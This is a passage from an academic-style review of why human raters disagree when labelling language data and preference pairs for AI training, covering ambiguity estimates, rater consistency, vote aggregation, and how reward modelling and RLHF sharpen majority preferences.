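The definition depends on raters withdrawing their mistakes and standing by their valid readings. But they reviewed their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so some may have dropped a valid reading because a colleague was more persuasive. In another VariErr item, it is hard to tell which happened. The premise is that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called the hypothesis false because the text gave cents, not dollars. Two others had written that the premise gives only the lowest price and leaves the highest open. In the second round, the rater who had answered "false" withdrew that answer, while two of the other three accepted it.

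This label is an error by the paper's test, but most of the other raters judged it valid. The test is probably right here, since "as low as" leaves the upper limit open. In that case the withdrawal was a correction, and the two raters who accepted the label had missed the point. But the record would look the same if a rater had given up a defensible reading. Raters withdrew 61 of their own explanations for "undecided", and the paper's figures imply that 35 of these had been accepted by a majority of the other raters.

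Jiang and colleagues read the LiveNLI explanations for signs that someone had misread the sentences, and found them in only 6 of more than 1,400 responses. In VariErr, raters withdrew 221 of 1,933 explanations. The raters and items were different, and a misreading doesn't always show in an explanation. Still, the gap suggests that many of the withdrawals were changes of mind about a judgement rather than discoveries of a misread word.

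A rater can also withdraw a label without giving up the reading behind it. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a young man who "finished his case" had finished pleading it. Three raters gave three different answers. The statement is true if the case is a legal one and false if it is a briefcase he has been packing. Someone who thinks of both possibilities will be undecided, which Elazar and colleagues suggest is the correct label. Over 76 such pairs, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.24, although similar projects had reached 0.61 to 0.70. Elazar and colleagues believe that people who have settled on one scenario find it hard to imagine another until something prompts them.

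Reading other people's explanations can prompt a rater to notice another meaning. A rater who had pictured a courtroom might see the briefcase explanation and withdraw "true", because the text doesn't rule out a briefcase. Withdrawing the label is correct, but VariErr would then record the original label as an error, even though the courtroom is still a perfectly good reading. This matters more for requests than for inference items, because an assistant's developer wants to know which meanings people find in a question, and "undecided" is not one of the responses to choose between.

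To limit social pressure, Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept the explanations anonymous, had raters work separately, and didn't require a consensus. The rise in alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 can't show whether these precautions were enough, because agreement tends to rise whether raters drop mistakes or minority readings. It would help to have some raters review only their own explanations and see whether they withdraw as many as raters who also see other people's.

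The definition can also fail in the opposite direction, when an author stands by a mistake. Either the author or most of the other raters rejected 153 "undecided" explanations. In 92 of those cases, the author stood by the explanation while most of the other raters rejected it. Few texts exclude every other possibility, so an author can easily defend "undecided" even after missing something that settles the question.

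### Letting language models write and check the reasons

Each VariErr rater spent about 41 hours on 500 items, a pace far too slow for a dataset of ordinary size. Counting votes is quicker, but rare labels are often valid. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of Nie and colleagues' 100 raters had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors by VariErr's test, compared with about 15 in a random selection. After reading the explanations, GPT-4 found 46 errors in the 100 labels it ranked most suspect, almost as many as the 47 found using the other three raters' judgements.

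Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, used language models for both rounds. For each of the 500 items, a model wrote every distinct explanation it could for each possible label, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported its label. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen models.

The models justified far too many labels. Three of the four gave an explanation for practically every label of every item, although the human raters had given an average of only 1.76 labels per item. All four models also scored their explanations lower when their other explanations for the same item were in view. The larger Llama model's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.65. This does not show that people do the same, but it is another reason to test VariErr's raters with and without the other explanations.

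To test whether removing errors improves training data, Zuo and colleagues trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the VariErr labels. The models then predicted how 100 people's labels were distributed on 550 other items. The researchers scored the predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Training on all the first-round labels gave a divergence of about 0.17. Removing the labels that their annotators had withdrawn made the predictions worse, raising the divergence to about 0.25.

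That might mean that authors had withdrawn valid readings that part of the crowd shared, but the crowd also makes mistakes, and a model trained without those mistakes will predict the crowd's labels less well. The measure also penalises confident predictions on items that divide people. Before any checking, the Llama models' labels amounted to an even three-way split on every item, and training on this uninformative guess gave a score of 0.12, better than either set of human labels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the withdrawn labels were errors.

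Checking improved the labels the models had generated. The divergence fell to 0.07 in the best case, when a model scored its explanations with those of all four models in view. When models chose which human labels to remove, a standard classification score rose, but the match with the crowd's distribution mostly did not improve. Zuo and colleagues call the method exploratory and warn that it could pass on the models' biases at the expense of minority perspectives.

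### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement comes from raters whose own judgments are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this inconsistency in ratings of harm, which depend on values and personal thresholds as well as on how people read a request. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the prompts.

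The paper's appendix supports a smaller number than the published 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% matches the two counts added together, but the second count comes from keeping the inconsistent raters, which is the opposite of filtering them out.

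The consistency measure compares the spread of a person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. It doesn't involve asking anyone the same thing twice. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm, so a careful rater could give two prompts on one theme very different scores. They also chose mostly borderline prompts, on which small changes in the panel can reverse a majority. Removing half the raters at random would presumably flip some verdicts too, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

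Ratings of near-identical prompts are better evidence. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of the comparisons, one person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In a separate dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one person saw the same "Hello" and friendly reply three times and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. These scores can't all express a settled opinion, so a team that treats every difference between raters as a valid perspective will preserve some noise.

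Repeating a question won't reveal a mistake if the rater misreads the sentence the same way each time. Asking for reasons can reveal it, if the rater recognises the misreading. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty from a rater's bias and from situational noise. It includes a diagnostic for whether a task is better described by one correct answer for everyone or by correct answers that differ between people.

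### Looking for ambiguity in the text

All these checks start from what raters did. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* for starting with the text. Suppose the premise is "John likes Mary" and the hypothesis is "John doesn't know Mary". Most people would see a contradiction, but John could like Mary as a fan likes a celebrity, without knowing her. Jayaweera and Dorr want a system to detect that the pair is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write out a version for each meaning, and only then judge whether the hypothesis follows.

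They mainly argue that ambiguity belongs to the wording, so a system could look for it without knowing who the raters were or what instructions the raters were given. Other sources of disagreement need to be checked first. Clearer instructions can fix a gap in the guidelines, and they regard a label based on overlapping words as more likely to be an error. But accepting a small addition such as "said the report" seems to them a real difference in how people interpret text. They offer no experiments and acknowledge that no established method yet separates ambiguity from other causes of disagreement.

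The proposal has two problems. Jayaweera and Dorr count inferences that are only probable as ambiguity, but people who disagree about Sir James's nod may have understood the sentence the same way. The linguists' categories also matched the raters' explanations poorly, which suggests that analyzing the wording will often miss why people disagreed.

A detector would also flag many items on which nearly everyone agrees, as with the advances in electronics. These flags are a nuisance in a benchmark but could be useful to an assistant, because the user who wrote a request may be one of the few people who read it in the less common way. Neither votes nor explanations will reveal a second meaning that none of the raters thought of.

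## How often raters disagree because a request is unclear

Most of the evidence so far comes from people judging pairs of sentences. In preference rating, the rater sees a request and two finished responses, and an unclear request can divide raters only if the responses follow different readings of it. If both responses to a question about football cover American football, it hardly matters that some raters had soccer in mind. To measure how often different readings divide raters, researchers need several judgements of the same pair of responses, which few preference datasets contain.

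### Two datasets with several raters per pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two preference datasets, both built mainly from real users' requests. For one of them, MultiPref, four raters from a pool of 189 judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. The raters, recruited through the site Prolific, picked the better response or called a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better.

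The other dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Over 95% of its requests come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart. The two responses to a request always came from different sources, usually two language models, so they were more likely to reflect different readings of the request.

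HelpSteer2's instructions to raters mentioned that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question, and during the project Wang and colleagues clarified how to score helpfulness when a request is unclear. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after this and several other changes. They then removed about 10% of the samples because raters were still more than 2 points apart, so the standard dataset leaves out the worst disagreements. Zhang and colleagues obtained all the individual judgements, including the discarded ones, for about 12,000 pairs.

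A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's raters had scored the responses separately, so a difference of 1 point in helpfulness counted as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

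These shares depend on how many raters there are, because one dissenter is enough to make a pair count as diverging. Suppose nine people in ten prefer response A and everyone's preference is strong. Four raters will then split 34% of the time, and three raters 27% of the time. Most HelpSteer2 pairs had three raters, so part of the gap between 39% and 24% may come from the difference in rater numbers. Most people could also agree on many of the diverging pairs.

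### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues took 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the disagreements by cause into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for each dataset add up to about 160%.

| Cause | What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which of two valid interpretations to follow | 20% | 22% |
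| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four categories) | Whether and how to decline | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

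One HelpSteer2 request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that people usually use by typing commands and reading the results. One response was written in the server's voice and described the server as robust and scalable. The other included an agreement to pretend, the marker "postgres=#" that appears when the program is ready for a command, and the question "Now what?" The request could mean playing a character, as in the first response, or behaving like the software, as in the second. If the user had added "and answer the commands I type", raters who preferred the first response would have had a good reason to switch.

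Even here, a vote for the first response doesn't prove that the rater read the request that way. Wang and colleagues had filtered out requests containing code because their raters lacked programming expertise. A rater who had never used a database might not recognise "postgres=#" and see only a response that did nothing.

Underspecification contributed to disagreement on roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref (20% of the 39% on which raters diverged) and 5% in HelpSteer2 (22% of the 24%). It was often one of several causes, so making the requests clear would have removed disagreement on a smaller share of pairs.

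The samples are small, and with 100 pairs, sampling error alone makes a figure of 20% compatible with about 13% to 29% in the full dataset. The categories also require judgement. When three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The two linguists who sorted the MNLI items agreed about as well, but their categories matched the raters' own explanations poorly.

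Other rows of the table may also include unclear requests. A MultiPref user asked "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", and one response said the expression was impossible to evaluate while the other offered a possible interpretation. The taxonomy lists this example under refusals for lack of ability, but the raters could only have disagreed because the request was hard to read.

A separate check gave a similar share. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses would divide raters and used it to pick the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark made from real conversations. Eight of them (16%) were underspecified, while 21 raised the question of whether the assistant should comply at all.

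### Length and technical level

Verbosity contributed to about twice as many disagreements as underspecification did. How often raters disagree because a request is unclear therefore depends largely on whether a rater who prefers the shorter response has different tastes or a different idea of what the user asked for.

Adding missing words to the request separates the football question from the goldfish poem, but it works less well for disputes about length, because "Answer in two sentences" would settle most of them whatever their cause. It is more useful to consider what the rater was trying to judge. A rater who thinks "this person wants a quick answer" is guessing about the user, who could correct the guess, while one who thinks "I can't stand long answers" is expressing a personal preference that doesn't depend on what the user meant.

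Disagreements about technical level seem to come mostly from raters' different guesses about the user. In one MultiPref request, someone had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other kept to the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A rater choosing between them has to estimate how much physics the user knows. The user didn't say, so the request is underspecified in the broad sense. Malaviya and colleagues list expertise, length, format and level of detail among the things a request can leave open.

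A request doesn't always make clear how long the response should be. In an example from HelpSteer2's instructions, the user provides a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" Both sample responses are correct, but "No" scores 4 for helpfulness and a complete sentence scores 3. In that case, brevity is part of the request. Raters have no such cue for the MultiPref question of whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift, which received responses of 356 and 53 words. The user might want help thinking it over or a quick opinion, and some raters may simply dislike long responses.

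Across HelpSteer2, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). That could mean raters ignored length, or that some rewarded it and others penalised it. Comparing each rater's judgements across many requests would help separate taste from interpretation. A rater who favours the shorter response to every kind of request probably just likes short responses. If the preference changes with the request, the rater is probably responding to the length each request seems to need.

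Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preferences, and say that over 75% are influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified requests. If choices about length and complexity are often guesses about the user, then unclear requests cause much more than a fifth of the disagreement. That conclusion may be too strong, because agreement rose only modestly when Malaviya and colleagues supplied context about what the user wanted. Only one of their six comparisons with human raters showed a statistically significant increase. Each comparison used 100 items and could have missed a moderate effect, but raters still disagreed a good deal when they had this context.

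### Counting the unclear requests

Estimates of how many requests are unclear, whether or not anyone disagrees about the responses, range from under 2% to well over half. In AmbigNQ, a dataset of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, annotators judged more than half of the questions ambiguous (56% in one part of the dataset). They counted a question as ambiguous if it had more than one plausible answer and they could write a more specific version of the question for each answer. "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" qualifies because the characters appeared in a short cartoon in 1987 and got their own prime-time show in 1989. A reader might never notice the second meaning without looking up the answer.

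Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, consider this definition too generous. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. AmbigNQ treats "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country, but all three describe the same place. When they rechecked 1,679 AmbigNQ questions, they changed 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. Their counts imply that the ambiguous share fell from 36% to 25%. It started below 56% partly because they had balanced the sample across categories and dropped 321 questions whose answers change over time. (The football question would probably have gone too, since the season starts on a different date each year.)

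The stricter definition suits an assistant that has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. Lee and colleagues also left out questions whose different readings lead to the same answer, because the assistant can answer those directly. Leaving out these questions creates a gap in the study of raters, because raters still read them differently and the next response may depend on the reading.

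The low figure comes from requests that developers use to compare assistants. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 of these requests from five benchmark datasets and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label them by type. It labeled 1.87% as ambiguous, 18.27% as incomplete (lacking essential information), and 76.17% as open-ended. A request could have more than one label.

The 1.87% and 56% figures differ for several reasons. The benchmark scheme has a separate category for incomplete requests, which includes some questions that AmbigNQ would call ambiguous. Its example of ambiguity is "What is a transformer?", and few requests contain a word like "transformer" whose meaning is unclear from the rest of the sentence. The types of request also differ. A factual question usually has a definite answer, which can change if the question is read another way, whereas a request to summarise recent research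 has many acceptable responses even under one reading. Finally, AmbigNQ's annotators worked out the possible answers, while GPT-4o classified the benchmark's requests.

When a language model counts unclear requests, the result also depends on which model is used. When Lee and colleagues told two older models to watch for ambiguity, Llama 2 classed practically every factual question in their test as ambiguous, but Qwen2.5 correctly classed many of the clear ones as clear. The result also depends on how the task is worded. Malaviya and colleagues asked three models whether the same 3,580 requests needed more context, and all three classed 1,881 (53%) as needing it.

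*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) counted requests that allow more than one correct answer. Three people classified 150 preference pairs, 25 from each of six datasets, and by majority vote put 106 in this group. Clear requests such as "Write a poem" would also count. In 26 of the 150 pairs, the two responses were paraphrases of each other, so a rater's reading of the request could hardly have favoured either.

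| Requests | What counted | Who judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ questions | More than one plausible answer, each with its own version of the question | Human annotators | Over half |
| 1,679 AmbigNQ questions | Answers that conflict | Lee and colleagues | 25% |
| 3,580 benchmark requests | More than one interpretation | GPT-4o | 1.87% |
| The same 3,580 | Missing essential information | GPT-4o | 18.27% |
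| The same 3,580 | More context needed | Three models, unanimously | 53% |
| 150 preference pairs | More than one correct answer | Three people, by majority | 71% |

The two middle figures, 1.87% and 18.27%, are probably the most relevant to preference training because they come from requests to assistants and are meant to separate missing information from open-endedness. The estimate that unclear requests contribute to disagreement on 5 to 8% of pairs lies between them. That estimate is plausible if raters often interpret an incomplete request the same way, or if both responses follow the same interpretation.

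### The same items in two formats

If unclear requests cause a steady share of disagreement, the same items should divide raters however the task is set up. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found little sign of this. They recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students judged each item in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between the two responses, or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better, which gave a score from -2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better).

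Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart. That happened on 9.8% of items with separate ratings and 13% with direct choices. They measured the overlap between these two sets by taking the harmonic mean of the fraction of each set that was shared, and got 0.25, where 0 means no items in common and 1 means identical sets. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

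How low 0.25 is depends on what two raters could have produced. If the two sets were unrelated, 9.8% of the items in one would fall into the other by accident, and 13% the other way round. The harmonic mean would then be

2 × 0.098 × 0.13 / (0.098 + 0.13) = 0.11.

About 9 items would be in common by chance, compared with about 20 observed. If an item counted whenever the students were far apart on either of its two responses, the overlap expected by chance would be closer to 0.15. The observed overlap is higher than chance in both cases, so something about the items carries over from one format to the other.

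The highest possible overlap is also well below 1 when each pair of raters is picked at random. If people are split evenly on an item and feel strongly, two random raters will disagree only half the time. Even if every disagreement came from items like this, a second pair would disagree on only half of the items that divided the first pair, so the overlap could not exceed 0.5. Dsouza and Kovatchev kept the same two students for each item, which raises the limit to about 0.86 if their answers are perfectly consistent. The limit is short of 1 only because one set is larger than the other. The actual overlap was 0.25, far below that limit, so the students' answers must have changed between formats.

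The students seldom changed sides, however. They gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) in both formats 60% of the time, and switched from one response to the other only about 12% of the time. Most changes were to or from "no preference". The 3-point cut-off is very sensitive to changes in the strength of a preference. If one student chooses "A much better" and another chooses "B a little better", their scores are 3 points apart and the item counts as ambiguous. If the first student chooses "A a little better" instead, the gap is 2 points and the item no longer counts as ambiguous, although the students still disagree about which response is better.

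The two formats also measure different kinds of disagreement. A generous student might rate the responses 5 and 4, and a strict one might rate them 2 and 1. The item counts as ambiguous because their ratings are 3 points apart on both responses, even though they agree about which is better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which made such differences more likely. No student repeated the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from students' ordinary inconsistency.

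Disagreement over a request with two clear readings should be more likely than most to appear both when students rate responses and when they compare them. A student who took the football question to be about the NFL would rate response A 5 and response B 1, and would then call A much better. A student who took it to be about soccer would do the reverse, so their ratings of each response would differ by 4 points. The 20 or so items that students disagreed on in both formats are therefore a good place to look for unclear requests, although some will be there by chance, and some in the half about harmlessness will be there because the students' values differed.

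## What happens when the votes are reduced to one label

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, a reward model can learn from every vote, but teams usually reduce the votes to one label first. According to Zhang and colleagues in *Diverging Preferences*, the standard practice is to use the majority's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the minority votes as noise.

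### Ways of reducing the votes

The table applies six methods to the football question, on which raters split 60-40 between response A (American football) and response B (soccer). For the average, each rater gives 4 points to the response that fits their reading and 0 to the other.

| Method | What the company stores | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | One date, for the sport the writer had in mind | Any other reading |
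| One rater per pair | A or B, with a 60% chance of A | Whether anyone would disagree |
| Majority vote | A | The minority's votes and the size of the majority |
| Average rating | 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B | Whether raters were lukewarm or divided |
| Adjudication | The choice that wins a discussion or an expert's ruling | The reading that lost |
| Dropping disputed items | Nothing | The request, along with the evidence that it is unclear |

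Even with one rater per pair, a reward model can learn how raters divide if the dataset contains many similar questions. If 60% of people favour American football and 100 questions about football are each judged by a different person, about 60 of the labels will favour it. But nobody can tell from a single item that it divides people. The split in the labels also depends on which raters are hired, and there may be few of them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations and compare its responses. In random groups of 40 from this population, the share who favour American football would usually fall between 45% and 75%.

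Averaging can turn a disagreement into a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) average scores from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and round to a whole number. If two raters slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the scores are -1, -1 and 1, and the average rounds to 0. The published dataset includes such ties, but the team did not train reward models on them. The team excluded pairs with larger disagreements, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

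Adjudication can also happen before most of the rating begins. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that preceded InstructGPT, the researchers compared summaries with a few raters, discussed their disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. While raters were being trained, they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. This teaches raters to apply the same interpretation, so their later agreement is weaker evidence that the task was clear.

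For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed best, then dropped items with gaps of more than 2 points. Their contractor also removed ratings by people who often disagreed with others, which could exclude someone with an unusual but valid way of reading requests. In total, these steps removed about half of all the ratings.

A request with two readings can look unanimous after passing through this filter. Suppose five people rate response A, and three of them have American football in mind. The five scores are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The filter keeps the three 4s because they agree best, and the rule for dropping items doesn't apply because the remaining ratings are identical. Whenever five people divide between two readings, at least three share a reading, so the filter hides the split every time. If 60% of the population has American football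 in mind and 40% has soccer in mind, about 32% of five-person panels would leave a unanimous record in favour of soccer.

Wang and colleagues filtered the ratings because noisy ones can make it harder for a reward model to learn which responses deserve a high score. A model trained on HelpSteer2 identified the better response in 88.8% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.1% for the same model trained on the earlier HelpSteer, which had one rating per response. But the requests and responses also differed between the datasets, and each benchmark item has one right answer, so the improvement doesn't show whether the filter removed valid readings of a request. The team allowed ratings to differ by up to 2 points, partly because they recognised that raters can disagree when a judgement is subjective.

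### From votes to a difference in scores

The effect of keeping or discarding the minority's votes shows up in the reward model's scores. Let d be the difference r_A - r_B, and let P be the Bradley-Terry probability of a preference for A. If the company keeps all the votes, the average loss is

-0.6 log P - 0.4 log(1 - P).

As before, the best fit is P = 0.6, where d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the company stores only the majority label, the second term disappears and the loss is -log P. This loss is 0.51 when d is 0.405, 0.13 when d is 2 and 0.007 when d is 5. Increasing d always lowers the loss, so d has no finite best value.

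In practice, training ends after a limited number of steps, and developers often add a penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, where λ sets its strength. For two responses and a majority label, the best difference between the scores is about 2.1 with λ = 0.1 and 3.9 with λ = 0.01. These figures are the same whether the vote was 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so the difference depends on λ and not on how the raters divided. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift towards probabilities of 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry models and uses another kind of penalty to prevent it.

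Small panels reduce the effect when a dataset has many similar requests. If five people judge each football question and the company keeps the majority's choice, A wins on about 68.3% of the questions. The fitted difference across them is then ln(0.683/0.317), or about 0.77, nearly twice the difference in the original votes. The majority label exaggerates the split more as the panels grow, even though larger panels measure it better.

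### How optimisation sharpens a split

A reward model that has learned the 60-40 split correctly still doesn't make the assistant give A 60% of the time. The assistant's training rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting model, the one trained on demonstrations. If A and B are the only possible responses, p is the assistant's probability of giving A, and q is the starting model's probability of doing so, training tries to maximise

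p r_A + (1 - p) r_B - β [p ln(p/q) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/(1 - q))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the assistant and the starting model, and β sets how heavily it counts. At the maximum, a small change in p no longer improves the total, which gives

p / (1 - p) = [q / (1 - q)] × exp((r_A - r_B) / β).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the first factor is 1, and substituting the fitted difference of ln(0.6/0.4) gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) in favour of A. Training therefore raises the raters' shares to the power 1/β. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derive the same relationship. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1.

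| Raters who prefer A | Assistant gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically always |

Optimisation can therefore remove a split that the data kept. Storing only the majority label makes this worse, because an unlimited difference in scores would push A to 100% for any β. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts an earlier argument that when all or nearly all labels favour one side, DPO fits them so closely that the penalty stops having an effect.

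The result also depends on the starting model. If its demonstrations came mostly from people who thought of soccer and it gave A only 1% of the time, the same 60-40 vote would raise A to 37% with β = 0.1 and to 1.5% with β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a very lopsided starting model makes the assistant disregard what a minority of raters prefer. Experiments on the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B produced this collapse.

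These formulas describe the best possible solution, and real training may stop well before reaching it. Sharpening is also useful when disagreement comes from mistakes, because favouring the majority filters them out. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the Anthropic preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error.

Even when both readings are valid, always giving A may be better than reproducing the raters' split. If users divide 60/40, as the raters did, always giving A suits 60% of them. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% would suit only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so sharpening makes the assistant right more often if these are the only two responses. But if a third response would serve both groups, neither policy would produce it, and the scores for A and B don't show that it is needed.

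### Indifference and an even split

If the raters split 50-50, the best-fitting difference in scores is 0. This split can occur when A and B are equally good wordings of the same answer and each rater picks one at random, in which case either response is fine. It can also occur when half the raters have one sport in mind and half have another, in which case each response is useless to half of them.

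Siththaranjan and colleagues use an even split to show that votes can hide which response is more valuable on average. Suppose one response is worth 0 to every rater, and the other is worth 3 to half of them and -1 to the rest. The second response is then better by 1 on average. If its values were 1 and -3 instead, it would be worse by 1 on average, but every rater would still vote the same way. Any method that uses only these votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

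Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish general indifference from two strongly opposed groups, but that two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions. A rater who chooses the American answer to two football questions is probably not choosing at random. To use that pattern, the company has to record which votes came from the same person.

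Dumoulin and colleagues simulated training on pooled comparisons that didn't record which rater had made them. One simulated rater liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee. The trained model produced lukewarm coffee, which neither of them liked. A lukewarm cup can win votes from both raters because each prefers it to many cups at the other end of the temperature scale.

They repeated the experiment with a small language model and 32,768 pairs of texts. One simulated rater preferred short texts and the other preferred long ones. After training on their pooled votes, the model often produced texts of medium length. When the votes came from a single simulated rater who liked both short and long texts but not medium ones, the model learned to produce both short and long texts. So the failure came from treating two raters as one. A company does the same when it pools votes from people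 who each see only one meaning of "football".

### The Borda count theorem

With more than two responses, a reward model has to combine the results of several comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. In the usual version of this rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. In the paper's version, the Borda count of a response a is

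BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum over b of p(a, b),

where n is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the share of votes that a receives against b. (A response counts as tying with itself.) The theorem says that the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). The hidden context, such as the sport each rater had in mind, affects the scores only through these shares.

The reason is easiest to see without the penalty on large scores. At the best fit, no small change to a response's score reduces the loss, which means that the response's predicted vote shares, summed over all its rivals, equal its actual shares summed the same way. Raising a response's score raises all its predicted shares, so a response with a larger actual total must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry later found it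 independently.

### A response that covers both sports

A third response, C, could give the starting dates for both American football and soccer. It would be longer than A or B but useful to everyone. If C is worth 8 under either reading, while A and B are each worth 10 under their own reading and 0 under the other, the 60 raters who think of American football rank the responses A, C, B, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

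| Response | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (American football) | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| B (soccer) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| C (both) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100 × 1 = 100 |

A wins the Borda count, although C has the highest average value. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model without a penalty gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and -0.27 for B. If the starting model gives all three equally often and β is 0.1, the best solution is to give A 93% of the time and C 6%.

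The votes don't show that C is worth 8. If it were a muddled answer worth only 1 to everyone, each group would rank the responses in the same order as it does now. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this: no method that always gives the same output for the same comparisons can always recover the order of the average values. Numerical ratings could help, because if raters gave the values in the table, averaging them would put C first. Keeping only the three ratings of each response that agree best would undo this, because the three kept for A, like the three kept for B, would all come from one group.

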